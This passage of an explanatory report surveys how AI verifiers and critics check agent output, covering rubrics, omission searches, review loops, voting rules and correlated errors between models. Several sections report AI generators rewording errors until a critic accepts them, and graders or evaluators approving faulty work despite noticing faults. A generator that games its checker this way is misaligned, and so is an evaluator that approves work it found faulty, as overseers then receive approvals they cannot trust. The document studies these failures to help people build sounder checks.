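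Peng and colleagues read through the models' mistakes and found two main kinds. One is partial satisfaction, in which the model treats fragmentary evidence as if it met the whole rubric. For example, one rubric required a table row on a particular study to include its title, its F-test (a statistical test) and industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed the row because the row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. A verifier that makes this mistake when looking for omissions falsely accepts an incomplete answer.

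In requirement expansion, the model adds a condition that the rubric does not contain. One report described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, which was enough to meet the rubric. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the report because it did not explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard. A generator that acts on this kind of false alarm will add text that the rubric does not require.

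A stricter prompt reduces partial satisfaction but encourages requirement expansion, so its effect depends on whether the model already tends to be too lenient or too strict. On a sample of the coding logs, a strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A model's tendency can also change with the task. GPT-5.4 was often too strict with coding logs and too lenient with research reports.

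Checking four or five rubrics in a single call also made all six models in this test less accurate on coding logs, often by more than ten points. The effect on research reports was smaller and less consistent.

Expert lists also have faults. Peng and colleagues discarded about 6% of their collected rubrics as ambiguous or impossible to check. One example is a requirement to use "the most up-to-date information" without a date or source to compare against. An expert also has to write the list in advance, so it covers only what the expert expected to matter.

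### A list the verifier writes itself

If there is no expert checklist, the verifier can write its own. It should do this before it sees the answer, as in Agent-as-a-Verifier, because otherwise it may list only what the answer already covers.

Models are worse at writing complete lists than at judging single items. Chen and colleagues gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked them either to list all the words that fit or to judge one word at a time. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 0.67 when listing and 0.93 when judging. With reasoning, both scores were about 0.98, probably because the model could apply the rule to each word in turn.

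No such rule generates everything a patient needs to know. Chen and colleagues also had models write a program's tests from a description of what it should do, which likewise requires working out what to check. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 considerably on this task but did not help GPT-5.1.

A second model can review the list, but for the same reason it will have trouble finding what is missing. In another experiment, researchers either added two wrong words to a list of synonyms or removed two correct ones, then had models review it. Two small Qwen models caught 71% and 86% of the added words but restored only 10% and 15% of the removed ones. A larger Qwen model restored 38%, but it also suggested more than five unsupported words for each list that was already complete.

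### Searching the source for unused facts

When the answer summarises a known source, the verifier can look for facts in the source that the answer omits. A verifier that flagged every unused sentence would be useless, because a good summary leaves out most of its source. Lin and colleagues studied the notes from 5,000 hospital stays, which averaged 580 sentences per stay. Nearly two thirds of these sentences, or about 370 per stay, had no counterpart in the clinician's own summary.

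Their system, OmitEHR, first ranks the sentences by importance. A small model, trained on past summaries, estimates how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence's content. A language model then checks whether the new summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences. If S is the set of source sentences and B is the summary, the candidate omissions are

Top₁₀₀(S) ∩ {s ∈ S : B does not cover s}.

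Two clinicians reviewed up to ten candidate omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 candidates per summary as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 when a language model ranked the sentences. Even with the better ranking, neither clinician confirmed about four in ten candidates. That ranking also depends on clinicians' past habits, so if they have usually left out an important kind of fact, the model will learn to rank it low.

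Fox and colleagues tried a method that needs no past summaries. One model call lists the facts in the transcript without access to the note. Another removes weak entries and grades the rest by importance, and further calls check whether each fact is in the note. The grading needs written instructions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement, two models' grades scored 0.18 without instructions, and a different pair's scored 0.66 with them.

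Most of the improvement came from giving each fact its own verdict. The plain prompt correctly ranked 57% of the pairs with an omission in the subset mentioned above. Adding the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 63%, and asking for a separate "present" or "absent" verdict on each fact raised it to 79%.

Averaging the verdicts on individual facts hides an omission. With 38 facts on the list, one missing fact lowers the average by only 2.6 percentage points, which is about how much the average varies among complete notes. Fox and colleagues instead flagged a note if any critical fact was absent. At the same false alarm rate of 2.1%, this rule caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while a cutoff on the average caught 7.6%.

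On the full set, the rule caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt instructing the model to list the facts and then check them caught more, though still only 36.9%, and flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. It cost about a tenth as much, but it signaled an omission only with a low score, while the longer method named the missing fact.

Both methods raised many more false alarms on notes from commercial AI scribes. The longer method flagged 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier audit had found no fault, though some of these probably had smaller gaps.

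Searching for omissions also can't replace checking stated claims, because a note can include an invented fact and still contain every real one. When Fox and colleagues scored notes by how many listed facts they covered, this method correctly ranked only 66% of the pairs with an added or altered fact, compared with 94% for the best ordinary prompt.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) proposes a way to test coverage without asking a model for a verdict. The method changes one fact in the source and measures how much less likely a model would be to produce the same summary. Changing the leaflet's "twice a day" to "three times a day" should make a summary that gives the dose much less likely, but should hardly affect the likelihood of one that omits it. The method still requires somebody to choose which facts to test.

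### What each list would catch in the leaflet

Suppose the patient asked, "How do I take these tablets, and what side effects might I get?" The table shows plausible lists for checking the three-sentence summary.

| List | Items | What the verifier flags |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's request | How to take the tablets; side effects | Nothing |
| A pharmacist's checklist for all leaflets | Dose; side effects; medicines to avoid | The missing warning about blood thinners |
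| The verifier's own list | Dose; side effects; medicines to avoid; pregnancy | The missing warning, and the lack of advice on pregnancy |
| A search of the leaflet | All seven statements | The warning, the advice about operations, the lactose and the address |

The request doesn't mention the warning, though a strict verifier might count it as part of how to take the tablets. The pharmacist's checklist covers the warning but not the advice about operations, which is too unusual for a general list. The verifier's own list covers the warning only because it happened to include medicines to avoid. The verifier's flag about pregnancy is a false alarm if the task was to summarise the leaflet, which doesn't mention pregnancy.

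A verifier can search a medicine's leaflet for everything a summary left out, but it must also rank the omissions so that a missing warning appears above the manufacturer's address. Where lactose ranks depends on the patient, since it matters a great deal to someone who can't tolerate it. The search will not find a warning that a regulator added after the leaflet was printed.

The verifier can misjudge an answer even when the right item is on its list. Suppose the generator adds "Tell your doctor about any other medicines you take." A lenient verifier might accept this as covering "medicines to avoid", although the summary still doesn't mention blood thinners. If the generator instead adds "Do not take these tablets with blood thinners", a verifier that reads extra requirements into the item might reject it for not explaining the risk of bleeding. A more specific item, such as "tells the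 patient not to take the tablets with blood thinners; no reason needed", would make both mistakes less likely.

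## Sequential, parallel and review-and-critique arrangements

Once a verifier has its list of claims and required items, the builder must decide when the verifier runs, what it receives, and what happens after it flags something. Google Cloud describes a dozen ways to build and connect agents. The sequential, parallel, and review-and-critique patterns cover most checking systems. In all three, an ordinary program, rather than a model, determines when each agent runs and passes work between them.

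### Who receives what, and who decides

In a sequential arrangement, the agents run in a fixed order and each one's output is the next one's input. For the report on the factory, the generator writes a draft. The verifier checks each claim in the draft against the register, adds a verdict, and passes the report to the reader. The process then stops, whatever the verdicts were. The reader decides what to do about a flagged claim, unless the builder wrote a rule for it in advance.

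An agent in a sequence won't check the work it receives unless its instructions tell it to. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares several ways of arranging agents that make forecasts. On one question, the later agents in a sequence gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

In a parallel arrangement, several agents work at the same time and a final step combines their results. In Google Cloud's example, a customer asks for a refund. One agent verifies the purchaser while another checks whether the purchase qualifies. A coordinator waits for both results, then either pays the refund or offers store credit. The builder has to decide in advance what the coordinator does if the results conflict.

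In a review-and-critique arrangement, a generator writes a draft and a critic checks it against set criteria. If the critic returns the draft with comments, the generator revises it and the critic checks it again. Google Cloud classes this as a form of its loop pattern, in which a program runs a series of agents repeatedly until a condition is met. If the draft never went back to the generator, the arrangement would be an ordinary sequence.

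*Developer's guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK* (Saboo, 2025) shows that the loop needs little code. The generator writes a database query and saves it as "draft". The critic reads the draft and saves either the word "PASS" or a description of the errors as "feedback". If the feedback is "PASS", the program ends the loop. Otherwise, the generator reads the feedback and tries again.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies the generator-critic pattern differently, as a short chain, because systems in production usually settle after one or two critiques. It reserves "loop" for systems that repeat until an automated check, such as a test suite, passes. The exit condition matters more than the label, because a test suite normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same code, while a critic may object to a paragraph it approved in the previous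 round.

Google's coding agent Jules uses a review-and-critique arrangement. *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes a critic that receives a proposed code change and its description, and flags problems without fixing them. Jules revises the change, and the critic can review it again until it finds nothing more to flag. The first version of the critic could not run code or search the web, and it had no correct solution to compare the change with, so its approval meant only that the critic had found no problems.

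### Several verifiers on the same claim

Parallel verifiers can all check the same claim or divide the work among them. These have very different effects on the error rates.

Suppose three verifiers check the same claim. Each falsely accepts 20% of bad claims and falsely flags 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent. If all three must accept a claim before it passes, then:

- A bad claim passes with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.
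- A good claim passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the verifiers flag 27.1% of good claims.

Under a majority vote, a bad claim passes if two or all three verifiers accept it, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. A good claim fails with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The table applies each rule to 1,000 claims, 900 good and 100 bad.

| Rule for passing a claim | False acceptance rate | False alarm rate | Bad claims passed | Good claims flagged |
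|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier accepts it | 20% | 10% | 20 | 90 |
| All three accept it | 0.8% | 27.1% | 1 | 244 |
| At least two of three accept it | 10.4% | 2.8% | 10 | 25 |
| At least one of three accepts it | 48.8% | 0.1% | 49 | 1 |

A majority vote improves on a single verifier in both columns. The unanimous rule is better only if accepting a bad claim does far more harm than flagging a good one. Here it stops nine more bad claims than the majority vote, but flags 219 more good ones.

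The table assumes that the verifiers err independently, which is often a poor assumption. If all three run on the same model and read the same misleading passage, they may make the same mistake. In the extreme case they err on exactly the same claims, and every rule in the table gives the single-verifier rates of 20% and 10% while requiring three times as many runs.

Verifiers that read each other's verdicts before voting are also no longer independent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes one case in which a minority of the agents had the right view, but it disappeared after the agents critiqued each other. Collecting the votes before allowing any discussion is safer.

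### Verifiers that divide the work

Verifiers can also divide the claims among themselves, or each look for a different kind of fault. Saboo's example is a code review in which one agent looks for security holes, another for style violations and another for slow code. A fourth agent merges their reports.

Dividing the claims among several verifiers saves time but doesn't change the error rates, since only one verifier sees each claim. Assigning each verifier a different kind of fault to look for may make each check more accurate, because models struggled with several requirements at once in the tests by Peng and colleagues.

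However, each added reviewer makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose each of the three code reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of sound changes and misses 20% of the faults in its own area. If any objection blocks a change, the reviewers together block 27.1% of sound changes, as under the unanimous rule above. They still miss 20% of security holes, because only one reviewer looks for them.

Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several agents examine a code change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. Another step then checks every suspected problem against how the code behaves and discards false alarms. The service only posts comments, so its findings can't automatically block a change unless the customer sets that up.

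Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers at the company marked fewer than 1% of the service's findings as incorrect, an encouraging result on false alarms. The share of code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Neither number measures how many faults the service missed, and the 1% figure could be too low because engineers may ignore wrong findings without marking them.

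### Model calls and waiting time

Counting model calls gives a rough estimate of what an arrangement costs and how long it takes, assuming that drafting, checking and revising each take one call. The total number of calls determines the cost, and the number that must run one after another determines the time.

| Arrangement | Total calls | Calls in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 1 | 1 |
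| Generator, then one verifier | 2 | 2 |
| Generator, then three verifiers one after another | 4 | 4 |
| Generator, then three verifiers at once; a program counts votes | 4 | 2 |
| Generator, then three verifiers at once; a model merges their reports | 5 | 3 |
| One critic, who approves after one revision | 4 | 4 |
| One critic, who approves after five revisions | 12 | 12 |
| Three critics at once, who approve after two revisions | 12 | 6 |

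A loop with r revisions and v critics working at once needs (1 + v)(r + 1) calls and takes as long as 2(r + 1) successive calls. If each call takes 20 seconds, a single check with no revisions raises the total from 20 to 40 seconds, and five revisions raise it to four minutes.

Actual checks often cost far more, because a verifier with tools makes many calls of its own. Anthropic's code reviews take about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 on average. A customer can choose to run one every time a programmer uploads a new version, and then pays for a review with each upload.

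In an account on Anthropic's website, Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs according to InfoQ (2026), compares a single agent with a team of a planner, a generator and an evaluator. Both had to build a program for making video games. The team cost more than 20 times as much. Its game was playable, while the characters in the single agent's game appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. The evaluator doesn't explain the whole difference in cost or quality, because the planner had also expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features.

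Whether an evaluator is worth paying for also depends on the generator's model. Rajasekaran found that with Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator caught significant problems throughout the work. Opus 4.6 handled many of the same tasks well alone, so Rajasekaran moved the evaluator to the end of the run. The evaluator still found missing features in a music program, including a record button that did not record.

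### When should a review loop stop?

A loop that ends only when the critic approves may never end, because the generator may be unable to fix the problem or the critic may find a new one each time. Saboo's sketch of the query loop has no limit on the number of rounds, so it would run indefinitely on a request that no valid query can satisfy. Google Cloud warns about this risk and suggests a maximum number of rounds as one possible exit condition.

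Anthropic's "outcomes" feature, which adds a grader to an agent's work, has such a limit. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the default is three rounds and the maximum is 20. The loop returns one of these results after each round:

- **Satisfied:** the work meets the criteria.
- **Needs revision:** the agent should try again.
- **Maximum iterations reached:** the limit ended the loop.
- **Failed:** the criteria don't fit the task.
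- **Interrupted:** the user stopped the work.

A program that uses the result must treat "maximum iterations reached" differently from "satisfied". The agent's last draft exists in both cases, but if the loop ended because it reached the maximum, that draft has not passed review.

A limit on rounds prevents an endless loop, but the allowed rounds may still be useless, because feedback may fail to change the answer even when it is right. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which models kept wrong answers despite critiques written with access to the correct answer. If the critic raises the same objection twice, a third round is probably a waste of money.

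The opposite problem is a critic that always finds another minor fault. Anthropic's code review documentation suggests reporting only important problems after the first review. Otherwise, a one-line correction can reach a seventh round of review over style.

Some builders stop the critique loop when two successive drafts are nearly the same. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) rejects this signal because both drafts can share an omission. It instead uses a single critique that must name exactly three flaws, followed by one revision, for two extra calls in total. This prevents an empty critique and an endless loop, but it forces the critic to invent flaws if the draft has fewer than three.

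### Revisions that break correct answers

A revision can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe this with two probabilities. Let α be the chance that a revision corrects a wrong answer and β the chance that it breaks a right one. If a share Q of the answers is right and all of them go through a revision, the new share is

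Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α.

Suppose revision corrects 40% of wrong answers (α) and makes 10% of right answers wrong (β). If 60 of 100 answers are right at first, revising them all corrects 16 and makes 6 wrong, which leaves 70 right. If 90 are right at first, it corrects 4 and makes 9 wrong, which leaves 85. The break-even point is an initial accuracy of Q = α / (α + β), or 80% in this example. Above that, revising every answer lowers accuracy.

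A verifier helps by sending back only the answers it flags, so the benefit depends on the share of flagged answers that were already right. The verifier described earlier accepts 20% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, it flags 90 right answers and 80 wrong ones, and revision breaks 9 of the right answers and corrects 32 of the wrong ones. If 980 are right, it flags 98 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and revision breaks about 10 and corrects about 6. The better the generator, the larger the share of false alarms among the flagged answers, so a loop that improves a weak generator's answers can make a strong generator's answers worse.

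Wu, Shen and colleagues tested several stopping rules, mostly on mathematics problems with known answers. A verifier voted eight times on each solution. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers in three of the settings. In the two "stress" settings, the researchers deliberately used a prompt that didn't suit the task.

| Setting | No revision | Five forced revisions | Stop when the estimated benefit is gone | Replace only with a clear lead in votes |
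|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B, favourable | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen-3B, stress | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, stress | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

The collapse came from a loop that forces five revisions, even of solutions the verifier has accepted, and few builders would run one. A more ordinary rule, stopping as soon as most of the eight votes accept a solution, scored 69.0% in the Qwen stress setting, about the same as not revising at all. The models were also small and older, and the prompts were meant to cause trouble. The experiment shows that a loop can do great damage, but it doesn't show that this usually happens in current systems.

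The rule in the fourth column estimates the verifier's error rates (α and β) from earlier runs and stops revising when another revision would probably do more harm than good. It needs up to 300 revisions with known results. It failed with Llama because that verifier accepted right and wrong solutions at almost the same rate, so its votes were nearly useless as evidence.

The rule in the last column keeps the best version so far and replaces it only if a new one gets at least five more of the eight votes. It lost some of the gain in the favourable setting, but its score never fell far below the score without revision. Its calculations assume that the eight votes are independent, which Wu, Shen and colleagues acknowledge may not be true.

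Keeping earlier versions is sensible even without the vote counting. Rajasekaran's evaluator sent website designs through 5 to 15 rounds. Later designs were generally better, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred one from the middle to the last one. In a setting closer to fact-checking, the legal system GANDR gave worse answers under a stricter audit rule.

### Answers that satisfy the critic without improving

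In each round, the generator receives the critic's objections. It can then correct an error or reword the error so that the critic accepts it. Neither requires training, since the objections are in the prompt.

A verifier's approval rate can rise after a round of revision even though accuracy falls. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. It approves 54 + 8 = 62 answers. After revision only 50 are right, but the wrong ones sound more careful and the verifier accepts 60% of them. It still accepts 90% of the right ones, so it now approves 45 + 30 = 75.

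This could not have happened on average if the verifier's error rates had stayed the same, because the approval rate would have been 0.2 + 0.7Q, which rises and falls with accuracy. A builder therefore needs to measure the false acceptance rate on revised answers as well as first drafts. In the Qwen stress runs of Wu, Shen and colleagues, revision broke a correct solution at some point in 55% of the problems. In 24% of those cases, a majority of the verifier's votes accepted the broken version.

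In a worked example from Anthropic, Nowicki and Bhat (*Outcomes*, 2026) had an agent write a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. A grader received a checklist of seven topics. It also had to open each cited page, find the quoted words and decide whether they supported the claim.

The first draft covered five of the seven topics adequately. It gave no figure for demand charges, which are fees based on peak electricity use. It also cited a news article for the losses of EVgo, a charging company, although the checklist required an annual or quarterly report filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The agent added the figure and cited a document from the SEC's website, but the grader identified the document as a press release and sent the brief back again. The agent then cited the annual report for 2024, and the grader approved the brief. The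 whole process took just under 13 minutes.

The grader correctly distinguished a press release from an annual report. But in its final approval, it appears to have accepted two things it should have rejected. The checklist asked for the company's most recent report, and by May 2026 a listed company would have filed several after the one for 2024. The quotation meant to support the loss was only the table's heading, which doesn't contain the loss. The last revision had fixed the fault that the grader named, and the grader overlooked the rest.

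Nowicki and Bhat say that a useful check depends mostly on how the checklist is worded. They warn that a grader approves everything by default. If the checklist item is whether the brief "covers demand charges", the grader can pass it after finding a paragraph on the subject. The grader has to find a specific figure if the item requires one in dollars per kilowatt or as a percentage of operating costs.

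### What should the verifier see?

A verifier needs the answer and something to check it against. The builder can also show the verifier the generator's reasoning, or have it work from the sources before it sees the answer.

Many builders withhold the generator's reasoning from the checker so that it doesn't sway the verdict. SAURON and GANDR do this, and Anthropic's outcomes feature gives the grader only the criteria and the finished work. That grader has the same tools as the generator and can open the sources itself.

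Withholding the reasoning costs money because the verifier must repeat some of the work. In the charging example, a new grader rechecked the whole brief in each of three rounds, making 18 citation checks in total, although only one of the six citations was ever in dispute. A builder could have the grader recheck only the changed passages, but it would then miss errors that a revision caused elsewhere.

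However, the generator's reasoning can contain useful evidence. It may show that the generator took the figure of 412 workers from memory and added a citation afterwards, or that a search failed and the generator continued anyway. A verifier that sees only the report has to find these problems itself. One compromise is to give the verifier a record of the generator's actions, such as its searches and their results, but not its arguments for the conclusion. Jules's critic receives the description of a code change, which helps it understand the change's purpose but may make it more likely to accept that the change works.

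A verifier is least likely to overlook an omission if it starts with only the sources and writes its own answer or list of required facts before it sees the other agent's claims. This arrangement also takes the most work, because the verifier has to read all of the sources.

There is little direct evidence on how much it helps to hide the first agent's reasoning from the checker. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the outcomes feature raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. But the feature also adds explicit criteria and rounds of revision, so hiding the reasoning may account for only part of the gain.

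Microsoft's figures for its Researcher agent have a similar limitation. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* quotes the company as saying that GPT drafts the agent's report and Claude reviews it. The reviewer checks whether the sources are reliable, whether the report answers the question and whether citations back the key claims, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade*. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), on Microsoft's blog, reports that this arrangement scored 7.0 points higher on 100 research tasks than the best earlier system, a Perplexity product. Comparing Researcher with and without the reviewer would better show what the review adds.

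Meiklejohn argues in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6* (2026) that a check is stronger when the checker examines the work in a different form from the one the generator produced. Running a program or viewing a screenshot of it reveals faults that are hard to see in the code. Rajasekaran's evaluator clicked through the finished applications like a user, and it had 27 criteria to test for one stage of the game project. The equivalent for a written report is to recalculate "6% more than a year earlier" from the two headcounts instead of rereading the sentence.

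### How often verification is missing or wrong

The most widely used figures come from MAST, a catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems that researchers at UC Berkeley published in 2025. They labelled failures in seven systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the shares for the category called task verification:

| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| The system stopped too early | 6.2% |
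| No verification, or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| Total | 23.5% |

Missing and incorrect verification together account for 17.3% of the failures that the researchers found. System design faults are the largest category, at 44.2%, and misunderstandings between agents make up most of the rest, although Meiklejohn calls task verification the largest. These percentages don't give the chance that a particular system will fail because of a bad check.

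*Think Locally, Explain Globally* applies the same labels to runs by newer models. Incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. The paper concludes that verification failures strongly predict a failed task. That is partly true by definition, because the label means that an agent approved faulty output, and a run that ends with a wrong answer will often have included such an approval. The figures for successful runs are more surprising, and suggest that these systems often recover from a bad check or that the missed fault did not affect the result.

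MAST's labels don't record whether anyone acted on a correct verdict. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) has a separate label for this in its own catalogue, "detection without consequence". Rajasekaran saw something similar in early tests, when the evaluator found real faults, concluded that they were unimportant and approved the work. The evaluator's judgements became reasonable only after several rounds of reading its logs and rewriting its prompt. Rajasekaran also set a minimum score for each criterion, and work that missed any minimum failed.

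## When the verifier makes the same mistakes as the generator

Suppose a plant opened in 1978, but many web pages give the year as 1987. A generator that learned from those pages writes "1987". A verifier that learned from the same pages and checks the claim from memory will probably pass it. The check then adds expense and delay, and makes the report look more reliable than it is.

Two agents' errors are independent if an error by one doesn't change the likelihood of an error by the other. A separate session or a different prompt doesn't guarantee independence. Two models may have learned the same misconception or may struggle with the same kind of claim. The voting rules described earlier lose much of their value when errors coincide.

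### How often two models accept the same false claim

The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly two models' errors coincide. It is zero if they are independent and positive if they coincide more often than chance would produce. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If the first model accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the second a share p₂, then both accept

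p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the share that both would accept if their errors were independent. The second is the extra share due to correlation.

Suppose the generator accepts 10% of false claims and the verifier accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. That rate can't exceed 5%, because the two can't share more errors than the verifier makes. The table applies these rates to 1,000 false claims, of which the generator accepts 100 and the verifier 50.

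| Error correlation | False claims both accept | Share of the generator's errors that the verifier passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 25% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 | 50% |

The verifier accepts 5% of all false claims in every row, but it may accept up to half of the false claims made by the generator it has to check. A builder who tests a verifier on errors from another source can therefore greatly underestimate its false acceptance rate on that generator's claims.

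### Why errors that pass one check often pass the next

A builder might add more checks and release an answer only if it passes all of them. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calls each check a gate and gives a theory of what happens when the gates' errors are correlated. In this theory, the first gate removes the errors that are easy to catch, so most of the errors that reach later gates are hard to catch.

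Suppose a verifier checks 100 wrong answers, of which 75 are easy to catch and 25 are hard to catch. If it accepts each easy one with a probability of 10% and each hard one with a probability of 90%, about 30 pass the first gate, and 22 or 23 of those are hard. A second gate with the same acceptance rates accepts about 21 of the 30, or 70%. If every wrong answer had the same 30% chance of passing each gate, only 9 would be left after two gates.

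Let p₀ be the share of answers that are right at the start and mₖ the share of wrong answers that pass all k gates. If the gates never reject a right answer, the share of released answers that are right is

p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)mₖ).

If the gates are independent and each accepts 30% of wrong answers, mₖ is 0.3ᵏ, which shrinks quickly as k grows. It shrinks much more slowly if some wrong answers are more likely to be accepted than others. Han worked through a case in which half the answers are initially right, a gate accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

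| Gates | Released answers that are right, independent gates | Released answers that are right, correlated gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

If the gates' errors are treated as independent, the model predicts that about one in 400 answers released after five gates will be wrong. If the errors are treated as correlated, it predicts one in 21. Han chose the model's parameters and has tested the theory only on simulated data. The figures show how much assuming independence could understate the error rate, but they don't measure that effect in any working system.

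A verifier may never catch some errors. Suppose half of the generator's answers are right, and the verifier always accepts the same 10% of the wrong ones. Even unlimited checks would leave 5 wrong answers for every 50 right ones, so reliability can't rise above 91%.

Adding gates can lower reliability when the verifier also rejects some right answers. In another of Han's examples, a gate accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. Reliability rises from 69% after one gate to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. Some wrong answers in this example pass almost every time, but few right answers do, so a long series of gates removes right answers faster than it removes those wrong ones.

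A builder can estimate the correlation by running the verifier twice on each of the generator's known errors. Suppose it accepts 30% of 1,000 wrong answers on each run, and accepts 153 both times. If the runs were independent, it would accept about 90 both times. The correlation is (0.153 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.3. The ceiling is much harder to estimate. In Han's simulations, fifty verdicts per answer could distinguish errors that the verifier never catches from errors that it accepts 97% of the time, but five barely could.

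### When a model checks its own answers

The simplest way to add a verifier is to run the generator's model again, but this verifier will probably share the most errors with the generator.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models treat an error differently when it appears in their own answer. It places a wrong statement, such as "the answer is 3" in reply to "what is 1 + 1?", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and keeps everything else the same. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in how often the model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply would have a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%.

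Tsui's average across 14 open models was 64.5%. Han cites this as the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking, but Tsui planted the errors, and the figure compares two success rates. Tsui also tested the models on errors they had actually made and left uncorrected, this time presented as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these, so roughly nine in ten survived.

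Running the same model as the verifier in a new session should avoid the blind spot, because it receives the answer as somebody else's text. But most of the model's real errors would still pass, in many cases probably because the model doesn't know the right answer.

The 14 models were also ones that answer without reasoning first. Tsui found that their training examples rarely contained corrections, whereas examples for reasoning models contained many. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The blind spot is therefore probably smaller in current reasoning models.

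In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged answers in a new session, without being told which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

Part of the models' tendency to accept their own wrong answers was general leniency, so the researchers had every model judge wrong answers from all six. After they adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high if it had written the answer itself. For example, a verifier that accepted 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% of its own at the lower ratio and 93% at the higher one.

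Shared errors also persist through revision. When the researchers used the verifier's verdicts as feedback over five rounds, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the question set, ended up wrong and accepted, and at most 5.9% ended up correct. However, medical images are a hard case. In a separate comparison, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones.

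A verifier that checks from memory can still catch some of the errors that its own model makes when writing, because a model can sometimes recognise a fact that it can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. During training, the models could tell right answers from wrong ones before they could produce the right answer. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on real facts with moderate coverage online, such as old basketball scores.

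This advantage fails when a fact changes. After further training on a new answer, the models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to verify them. If a generator copies an outdated answer from a document, a verifier that relies on memory may well accept it.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems with known answers and judge one another's solutions without seeing those answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared generators on the same problems, so problem difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3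 are from the same family, which may have contributed to the gap, but nearly every verifier showed the same pattern.

Weak generators often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong generator is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there. The solution reads well, so the verifier has to solve that part of the problem itself to notice the missing case.

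Suppose the weaker generator gets 60 of 100 answers right and the stronger one 80, and the verifier accepts every right answer. At the rejection rates above, 13 of the weaker generator's 40 errors pass, compared with 17 of the stronger one's 20. About 82% of the weaker generator's accepted answers are then right, and 83% of the stronger one's, so the check has removed almost all of the difference between them. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect on one group of mathematics problems, where the gap in accuracy between a 9-billion- and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model shrank from 10.3 to 2.5 points with GPT-4o as the verifier.

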